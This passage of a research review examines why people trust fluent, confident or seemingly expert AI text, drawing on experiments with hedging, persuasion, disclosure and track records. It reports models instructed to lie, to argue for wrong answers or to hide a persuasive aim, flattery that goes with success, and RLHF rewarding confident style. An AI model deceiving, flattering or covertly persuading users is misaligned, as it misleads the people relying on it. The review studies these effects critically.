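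According to Reber and Unkelbach, fluency should have only a weak effect on belief when people already know the facts, and the effect fades once they learn to distrust the feeling of ease. Stopping to ask whether a statement is true may also weaken the effect. That would explain why repetition did not raise truth ratings in Griffin and colleagues' experiment when people had already rated the statement for truth.

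These results may not apply to a model's paragraphs, which are not always easy to read. In Carrasco-Farré's study, Claude 3 Opus's arguments were harder to read than the human ones. People who call model prose fluent usually mean that it is polished, with correct grammar, orderly paragraphs and a professional tone. Readers might trust polished text even when it takes some effort to read, because polish used to be evidence about the writer.

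### What polished writing used to reveal

Good writing used to take effort, but less effort from capable people, so it was evidence of ability. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. Suppose that looking able is worth $20 to any job applicant, and that a tailored application takes $10 worth of an able worker's time but $30 worth of a less able worker's. The able worker gains $10 by writing one, while the less able worker would lose $10 and doesn't bother. The employer can therefore tell them apart by their applications, even if the job involves no writing. If a language model cuts both costs to almost nothing, both workers send a tailored application and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

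In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short coding jobs with a brief proposal and a price. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, and used click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because it predicted how much effort the applicant had made, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job.

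After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market without the written signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

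Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar change after a tool for writing cover letters became available. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers, and employers began to rely more on applicants' work histories.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument from employers to readers in general. It describes a "fluency trap", in which people go on trusting fluent text as if it were still hard to produce. The hiring evidence supports only half of this. Written applications did lose their value as a signal, but employers noticed and relied on them less. An employer loses money on a bad hire and soon finds out. Someone who reads a chatbot's account of ancient history may never learn that it was wrong, so they could go on trusting fluent text for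 longer. Tailoring is also different from fluency, since a proposal written in clumsy English can still fit a job closely.

Some readers still infer competence from style. In *LLM or Human?* by Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), one reader thought a research abstract written entirely by a model was the work of a well-educated researcher who clearly understood the problem. We can't tell from one remark how common this inference is, or how much it makes readers believe a claim.

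### Longer explanations and hedged answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separately varied the length of explanations and how certain they sounded. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. There were three lengths and three degrees of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

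Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often readers gave the correct one a higher chance of being right. Suppose a reader gives two correct answers 90% and 60%, and two incorrect ones 70% and 50%. The correct answer is rated higher in three of the four pairs, for a score of 0.75, while guessing would score 0.50 on average. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

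The longer explanations also gave more reasons, so length was not the only difference. One question asks what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The shortest explanation only says that the answer is velocity, while the long one also discusses direction, mass and momentum. A reader who cannot check the physics might reasonably expect a wrong answer to be harder to justify at length. That expectation was wrong for these models, but a reader who trusts a long explanation for that reason is not simply being swayed by extra words.

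Expressed certainty also strongly affected trust. Readers trusted an answer most when the model claimed to be sure, less when it was "somewhat sure", and least when it was not sure. This comparison is cleaner because the sure and unsure answers differ by a single word in the briefest version. But it doesn't test fluency, since "I am not sure that the answer is A" is as fluent as "I am sure that the answer is A". The difference is information about reliability, which readers are right to use if the speaker hedges at the right times.

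Models do not usually hedge at the right times. The probabilities that the three models assigned to their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who judged the answers from the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated more accurately whether the model was right. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most readers lacked the knowledge to find a better answer than the model's.

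### Does conviction explain a model's lead over people?

Confident wording could also help a model persuade people in conversation. Liu and colleagues had 708 people take a ten-question quiz while talking with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers secretly told the persuader, human or model, to argue for the right one or the wrong one. The table shows how often people chose the answer the persuader argued for.

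| Answer the persuader argued for | Claude | Human persuader | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Liu and colleagues analysed the language of the chats and suggest that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction. They did not vary conviction, so this explanation rests on a correlation. The human persuaders also wrote far less per chat than Claude, which left them little room to express conviction or give reasons.

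Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders did not. People may have learned to discount a confident tone after it had misled them, or to discount whatever Claude told them, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

The contest with expert persuaders gives indirect evidence about the effect of confident wording. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to human length and speed, the models only tied with coached debaters, even though the models made more than twice as many claims. If confident wording gave models a large advantage, they should have won. But the debaters averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience and probably sounded just as confident, so confidence may have helped both sides equally.

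### Persuasive and neutral explanations

An experiment by Marusich and colleagues comes closer to changing tone alone. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

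People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation. Reliance was about the same with persuasive explanations, and it seemed to taper off with extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. People also took longer to decide after reading an extreme explanation. The share who did better than the AI was 30% with no explanation, 31% with a neutral one, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles, but these differences could be due to chance.

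The presence of an explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than its style. But participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which would have quickly exposed empty rhetoric. The explanations also varied in persuasiveness but were all fluent, so the study did not test the effect of bad writing.

### Opinions written with a model's help

Researchers can compare polished and unpolished text by having a model improve a person's writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote a second version from the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the two versions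 without knowing that a model was involved.

| Readers' impression | Change with the model's help (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The text is relevant | +8.7 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |

In a later experiment, 7,996 new readers rated their own opinions before and after reading a selection of these paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues had chosen 200 pairs in which the model's help had changed readers' impressions most and 200 in which it had changed them least. Overall, the model-assisted paragraphs shifted opinion by 1.41 points more than the unassisted ones on a 100-point scale. The model-assisted version was 2.87 points more persuasive in the first group and no more persuasive in the second. Evidently, the model's help made a paragraph more persuasive only when it made a difference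 that readers could perceive.

The data cannot show which difference made the paragraphs written with the model's help more persuasive, because impressions of the text and its writer tend to rise and fall together. The text seemed clearer and the writer more confident, but the largest change was in how informative the paragraph seemed, which probably reflects its content more than its polish. The model's help also changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with the largest change probably include many poor human paragraphs that would have lost to any competent writer's version.

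The paragraphs in the persuasion experiment all came from bullet points, which left the model free to add arguments. When the model worked from a full paragraph, its help changed readers' impressions by an average of 5 or 6 points instead of 10. The content differed least in these cases, but the persuasion experiment did not include them.

Akpinar and colleagues compared machine-learning abstracts with versions rewritten by a small Llama model. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers who did not know the source rated the rewritten abstracts higher for clarity (an estimated average of 0.82, against 0.63 for the originals) but lower for trust (0.28 against 0.38). Only 33 readers took part in this part of the study, so both gaps could easily be noise, and rewriting an abstract to a word limit can also remove content. The results show no sign that clearer wording increased trust among these readers,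 who knew the field.

### Fluent fabrications

Zhang and colleagues report what looks like the most direct evidence for a fluency trap. They showed 81 people short summaries about the history of silk, the chemistry of matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and the others matched them in length and tone but contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in China and a molecule called "Theanine-B". When nothing on the screen indicated which summaries were accurate, readers rated the fabricated ones 6.28 out of 10 for accuracy on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43).

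Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers judged the passages by their fluency instead of their truth. Some participants' comments support that reading. One found the passages "believable and well written", and another judged accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed". But every summary in the study was fluent, so the experiment can't show whether fluency affected the ratings. The researchers had also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, so ignorance alone could explain the result. Readers who know nothing about ancient silk production might have given a clumsily written fabrication 6.28 as well.

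The result also does not show that readers found truth and fabrication equally believable. A difference of 0.50 with a p-value of .43 implies a standard error of about 0.63, so the 95% interval for the true summaries' average minus the fabrications' is roughly

−0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.63 = −1.7 to +0.7

Readers could have favoured the true summary by up to 0.7 points, or the fabrications by up to 1.7. Even this range assumes that the topics were equally believable. When no signal was on the screen, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the fabrications were always about silk or matcha. If quantum computing sounds less plausible than silk or matcha, readers would rate its summary lower whether or not it was true.

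Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) use the same phrase with even less evidence. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, they attribute a "fluency trap" to GPT-4 because people rated its news fragments as more human-like than those of six other models. They did not measure fluency or any other feature of the text, and people can find a text human-like without believing it.

### A display of verified claims

A display beside a text could show readers how well its claims hold up if they cannot judge this from the wording. Zhang and colleagues tested a sidebar that showed a rating for the whole text, the number of verified claims (such as 5 out of 5) and the names of the sources. With the sidebar, true summaries averaged 8.08 and fabrications 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points. With a banner that only disclosed AI authorship, the gap was 1.66.

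In the experiment, though, the researchers set the display by hand. It always showed a high rating for true summaries and a null rating for fabrications, so readers could effectively get the answer from it. The experiment shows that people believe such a display even when it contradicts a fluent text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. Also, the fabricated summary shown with the display was always the one about matcha.

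They built an automatic version and tested it separately. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives every source a weight based on the site's reputation and how well the result matches the claim. It also has the model answer the question five times and checks how often the answers contradict each other. If s is the total weight of the sources found for one claim, and P is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other, the score is

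D = (1 − P) × tanh( (1/5) × Σ s^1.2 )

The sum runs over all the claims, and the function tanh keeps the score below 1. Zhang and colleagues call the score "provenance density", but the formula doesn't divide by the number of claims. Suppose a text makes two claims, each confirmed by one reputable site with a weight of 1, and the model's answers never contradict each other. Its score is tanh(2/5) = 0.38. A second text has ten such claims and ten more that the search cannot confirm. It scores tanh(10/5) = 0.96, although half its claims have no support. A long list of facts would therefore raise the score, much as it may impress people.

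This could also explain one of the study's findings. Answers about established knowledge scored 0.79 on average and answers about recent events 0.64, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the score reflects how settled a subject is. But the answers about established knowledge were also longer, at 98 words against 54, and contained more claims.

In a test on 200 answers, 41 of which another model had judged false, the score barely separated true from false. It reached 0.535, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64, on the same kind of scale that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers, where 0.50 is chance. The web evidence alone scored 0.47, since many pages support popular misconceptions. Checking for contradictions alone did best, at 0.60. It reached 0.92 on recent events, but only three of those answers were false. The system took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow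 for ordinary chat. People who trust a display this inaccurate could believe more false claims than they would without it, but the experiment did not test this.

### How much of the effect belongs to fluency?

To show that fluency affects belief, an experiment has to change the wording while keeping the length and the claims the same.

| Comparison | Same length? | Same claims? |
|---|---|---|
| More and less visible letters (Reber and Schwarz) | Yes | Yes |
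| "Sure" and "not sure" (Steyvers and colleagues, briefest version) | Nearly | Yes, apart from the certainty |
| Long and short explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | No | No |
| Claude and paid persuaders (Liu and colleagues) | No | No |
| Persuasive and neutral explanations (Marusich and colleagues) | Roughly | Not checked |
| Assisted and unassisted opinions (Röttger and colleagues) | Roughly | No |

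Only the first two comparisons come close to meeting this standard, and neither involves polished prose. The first found a small effect for isolated statements. The second shows that people respond to how sure a speaker claims to be, which is different from fluency. None of these studies estimates the effect of fluency in whole paragraphs written by models, with length and claims held constant. The simplest test would be to add spelling mistakes or awkward sentences to otherwise identical model text, but none of them did this.

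The indirect evidence suggests that fluency adds little beyond content. Fluent conversations without facts did poorly, persuasive wording did no better than neutral wording, and instructions to pack in facts made models more persuasive even though dense text should be harder to take in. But all of this evidence compares fluent texts with each other. Fluency cannot explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between two models that both write well, but it could still make both more persuasive. For example, readers might not take a factual answer seriously if it contained several spelling mistakes.

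## Does it matter whether the model seems expert?

A speaker can seem expert because someone introduces her as a professor, because her earlier advice turned out right, or just because her answer sounds like the work of a person who knows the subject. A language model's label, track record and manner can also make it seem expert, and researchers can vary each one to see whether people follow the model more.

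Research on human speakers gives some reason to expect that a model will be more persuasive if it seems expert. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 review by Pornpitakpan as evidence that a source's expertise, trustworthiness and likeability affect how persuasive its message is. It also cites experiments in which people relied more on advisers who had been accurate before. In one of these, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the years of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without being given the right answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450, for example, is clearly unreliable. But the advisers in such studies mostly gave a number or picked one of two options, so they couldn't use arguments to persuade people despite a bad record.

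### Experiments that change only the label

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. About 95% of readers with the AI label and 89% of those with the human label believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference.

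Both labels claimed expertise, however. The experiment tested whether it matters that an expert is a machine, and it included no text attributed to a non-expert for comparison. Gallegos and colleagues had also told GPT-4o to use evidence and endorsements from experts, so readers could see experts cited in the text under either label.

The result was similar in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI or an "expert", and gave it a neutral or human-like tone. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels or the tones. Among people told they were talking to an "expert",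 only 45% clearly wrote about it as a human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Other studies did find that people rate a text or its author lower when they think an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than to a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they thought the advice just as good and were just as willing to use it. Gallegos and Boissin measured changes in belief, whereas these studies mostly measured opinions of a text or its author, and a reader can think less of an author but still accept the argument.

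The survey also reports that people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. Since they saw no label, something in the text must have caused that preference.

Studies of labels don't all agree, even about belief. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which messages correcting false claims persuaded people more when they seemed to come from a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that the AI label may be a handicap on some health questions. But labels that give people information about the speaker's motives have larger effects.

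### Disclosing the aim to persuade

A source's credibility depends on its trustworthiness as well as its expertise, and its motives affect its trustworthiness. An expert with an agenda may know the facts and still select them misleadingly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led people to see a model as politically biased. Those people rated the model less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger of two versions, while their trust in chatbots in general fell by only 0.10.

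Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared labelling a chatbot as an AI with also disclosing its intent to persuade. Their 1,500 British participants chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies, using the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The model had the same instructions in all three groups. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, in the style that the European Commission recommends for labelling AI content. For the third group, the card also stated "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted its instructions, including the one to keep its aim secret.

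| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably had no effect because people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. In every group, 98 or 99% knew this, and 29.5% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved the shift. People who saw the disclosure said they argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not rush through it. After the two compulsory rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

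People who have just read that a chatbot was told to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, which could explain part of the reduction. On the other hand, the experiment had no group that talked about something unrelated, so some of the 6.3 points may be drift that would have happened anyway. In that case, the disclosure removed more than half of the real effect.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had also told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and found no detectable loss in persuasion. The two tests differ in several ways.

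| | Costello and colleagues | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | The AI would try to change their minds | The AI's aim, position, method and instructions, including secrecy |
| People in the groups compared | 132 and 333 | 497 and 494 |
| Subject | A conspiracy theory the participant believed | A policy on which AI had been persuasive before |
| Persuasion lost (95% interval) | 1.8 points (−2.5 to 6.1) | 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3) |

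Sample size could explain the conflict, but only just. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure removed 52% of the shift (6.8 / 13.1). The standard conversation about conspiracy theories lowered belief by 10.9 points, so the same proportion would be

0.52 × 10.9 = 5.7 points

That is within the earlier test's interval, near its upper end, but Costello and colleagues' own estimate makes a loss of more than half of the effect very unlikely.

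The topic may also matter. Someone who has just described a conspiracy theory can see that the AI is arguing against it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the persuasive intent was already obvious. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in their own study knew that the chatbot represented "a campaign promoting this policy", which made its intent fairly clear.

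The wording seems a better explanation. People told that an AI will try to persuade them can still think it will do so honestly, but not if they're told it was instructed to hide the attempt. If that is right, people were reacting more to the secrecy than to the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so we can't tell from their data which one people reacted to. To find out, researchers could tell one group only the aim and another group both the aim and the instruction to hide it, keeping the policies and chatbot the same.

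### Advisers with a good or bad record

People who use a chatbot regularly also have their own experience of it. Jones and colleagues tested how much this experience matters by giving people advisers that were always right, right half the time, or always wrong.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, one of them correct, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The advisor was a model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The first four discussions established its track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

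The first experiment used GPT-4.5 and had 123 students, who saw the correct answer after each discussion. The second had 128 students, who got no feedback. The table shows how often students ended up choosing the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
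| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

These rates are high partly because the fifth question was one that the student was unsure about. If c is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of switching without any persuasion as

(1 − c) / 2

A student who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time, which is about the average for these questions. An adviser that had just made four errors in a row, all pointed out to the student, still got the student to switch much more often than that.

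The AI adviser persuaded almost everyone in the second experiment, so a good record could add little. The third experiment therefore used the question that each participant had answered *correctly* with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and replaced half of the conversations with a hint that gave the adviser's answer without reasons.

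| | Feedback, adviser right so far | Feedback, adviser wrong so far | No feedback, adviser right so far | No feedback, adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Feedback on the adviser's record made a large difference, but it could also mislead people. The 67% are people who abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of, because feedback had taught them to trust an adviser that had been right four times and was now wrong.

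Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser won more often than the always-right one, 48% to 38%, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .35), so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advice. The result also doesn't rule out an effect of the adviser's record. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so an always-right adviser could have had an advantage of up to 10 points. The two experiments together provide the strongest evidence that people cannot judge an adviser's record without feedback.

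This result may differ from Yaniv and Kleinberger's because the advice took a different form. A date that is centuries off is obviously wrong, but either of two options can sound plausible once a fluent adviser has explained it. Jones and colleagues also balanced how often the adviser agreed with the participant, which removed another clue people use to judge advisers.

### What the bare hints add

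A hint contains no argument and has almost no style of delivery, so a person who follows it can only be relying on the adviser's identity or record. Overall, the adviser succeeded 42% of the time in conversations and 17% of the time with hints, so most of its success came from what it said in the conversation. The comparison is slightly biased against hints, because the instructions attributed them to "an experimental AI assistant", while people in the conversations just had an adviser.

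It is less clear whether conversation also builds trust faster than hints do. With feedback, a good record raised the success rate by 46 percentage points in conversation (67 − 21) and by 19 for hints (25 − 6). Jones and colleagues tested the difference in odds instead, where the two effects look more alike:

(0.67 / 0.33) / (0.21 / 0.79) = 7.6

(0.25 / 0.75) / (0.06 / 0.94) = 5.2

The difference was not significant by this measure, and was barely significant when measured by the change in participants' confidence (p = .049). Jones and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that people learn how well the adviser's answers predict the truth, as they might with a weather vane, and don't need a personal relationship with the adviser to do so.

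### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant and received feedback. The model's answer prevailed in 83% of discussions and the human adviser's in 65%, including discussions in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, the model's answer prevailed 83% of the time and the human adviser's 50%.

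The study's abstract describes this as greater trust in AI, but the human advisers also gave much weaker advice. They were members of the public arguing for a randomly assigned side, and their messages were a quarter as long. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

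The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those advised by GPT-5, 94% correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also thought it was an AI, and this group followed the advice about as often as those who thought the adviser was a person (51% and 47%). Participants were not randomly assigned to these beliefs, but the result agrees with the experiments on labels.

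A good record helped the model much more than it helped people. On the last question, GPT-5 won 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that a human adviser's poor explanation could cancel the trust gained from a correct answer, which would explain why a good record helped even bare hints more than it helped people.

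They also conclude that people start with high trust in models and lose it rather than gain more. The fall is fairly clear, since the half-right adviser's success rate dropped from 77% to 54% over the first four questions of the first experiment. The evidence that good advice gains little trust is weaker. When GPT-5 was always right, its success rate rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the 83% came mostly from discussions in which the model had the truth on its side, while the 90% came from an even mix. An unplanned analysis comparing even mixes found a rise from 74% to 90% (p = .04).

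### Does the truth have an advantage?

People seem unable to reliably tell a sound argument from an unsound one, so they need an adviser's track record to protect them. Costello and colleagues found that models arguing about conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser won 76% of the time with a true answer and 82% with a false one, a difference that could be due to chance.

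A truth advantage did appear when the researchers pooled all four experiments. They used only the first and last discussions so that the adviser's record would not distort the result. Models won 81% of the time with a true answer and 71% with a false one. The advantage varied with how confident the participant had been, and the table shows the rates predicted by the statistical analysis.

| Participant's initial confidence | Model argues for the true answer | Model argues for the false answer |
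|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

People who are unsure therefore seem to be about as easy to mislead as to correct. Confidence helps people who are right resist being misled, but it doesn't make people who are wrong much harder to correct. This is encouraging, though few answers benefit. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and right (0.21 × 0.55).

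The advantage of true answers also seems to depend on conversation. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, without feedback, models won 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. For bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Arguing for a false answer can expose its weaknesses, and models sometimes conceded. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and the false answer was that it reaches half of its tenth-day size on day 5. Models defending this answer conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer and in one of 1,467 when defending a true one.

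Without those concessions, the overall truth advantage for models fell just short of statistical significance, but its link with confidence became slightly stronger. So the advantage does not come only from models conceding. It may still be an advantage for the answer the model itself would have given, rather than for the truth. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would probably have got most of these questions right, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

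The advantage of arguing for the true answer was larger for human advisers in the fourth experiment, who won 65% with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 won 78% with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that was not quite significant. People did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after initially choosing the true one. Perhaps they find it hard to defend something they don't believe, which seems to be less of a problem for a model with permission to lie.

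Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. In terms of Petty and Cacioppo's theory, motivation seems to have mattered more than ability, although a student who calls herself good at physics may still know too little to refute GPT-4.5.

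### Flattery, praise and warmth

To see which tactics went with success, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 14 features in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the strongest positive association. When a model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it would win were 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for the length and tone of the participant's own opening. If a model would otherwise win half the time, that means

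2.5 / (1 + 2.5) = 71%

Flattery was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that it persuades people. Models may flatter people who already seem agreeable, and the adjustment may not fully account for that. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Misleading statements were also correlated with persuasion, but the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

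These models apparently didn't persuade people by citing experts. Appeals to authority occurred in only 6% of conversations, and persuasion was less likely in those conversations, possibly because the models used such appeals more with people who disagreed. The association disappeared when the analysis included the other tactics.

A randomized experiment produced different results on praise. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults about an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 then presented prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

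The arguments were the same for everyone, but their presentation varied. The warm version included emojis and praise for the participant's questions. The tailored version used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies to explain the arguments. A third version was both warm and tailored, and a plain one was neither.

The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone weakened the effect by 7.2 points and tailoring alone by 7.1. The version with both was 3.6 points weaker than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments with irrelevant material, but they tested neither explanation. Their sample could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the ones they found, and significant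 results from small samples tend to be exaggerated, so the 7-point estimates may be too high.

The experiment is the only randomized evidence here on anything like flattery, and it showed no sign that praise helps. It doesn't refute the finding on flattery, though, because praising a question is milder than flattering a person, and the emojis may have caused the harm.

The style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every version, 54 to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. Yazan and colleagues see this as deference to AI over experts, but people may also have changed their minds because the experts spoke first and never got to reply.

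### The impression left by the answer

Neither warmth nor tailoring changed people's emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. On a seven-point scale, trust in its competence averaged 5.1 for the plain version and 4.8 or 4.9 for the others, and the differences were not significant. The experiment was right to change the assistant's manner while keeping its arguments fixed, but the lack of change in perceived competence limits what it can show about apparent expertise. Participants who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, but they rated their trust after making their decision, so being persuaded could have raised it.

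The same problem affects the ratings from the advice experiments. Participants rated GPT-5's reliability 5.4 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.3 if it had been right half the time. A perfect record didn't raise human advisers' ratings in this way, although participants thought human advisers had been wrong about as often as GPT-5 when their records were the same. GPT-5 may have benefited more from a perfect record because it sounded expert or because it explained its advice better. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person.

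Of the three kinds of apparent expertise, track record has the best evidence behind it. Jones and colleagues assigned track records at random, and they had a large effect in all three experiments with feedback. The evidence for an expert label is much weaker, though none of these studies compared an AI labelled as an expert with an ordinary one. The gap between conversations and bare hints shows that the answer itself matters a great deal, but no experiment has separated the effect of how expert an answer seems from the effect of how good its arguments are.

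A bad impression doesn't protect people much either. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just taken its advice. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally.

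## How does training produce these habits?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which gives it many ways to answer a question. Post-training then makes some of those ways more likely. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. If raters favour certain wording, the model will tend to use it more, whether or not its developers intended that.

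### From ratings to style

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned from good example answers. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2:

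P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well.

Suppose two replies are equally accurate, and raters choose the longer, more confident one 55% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score that reply higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

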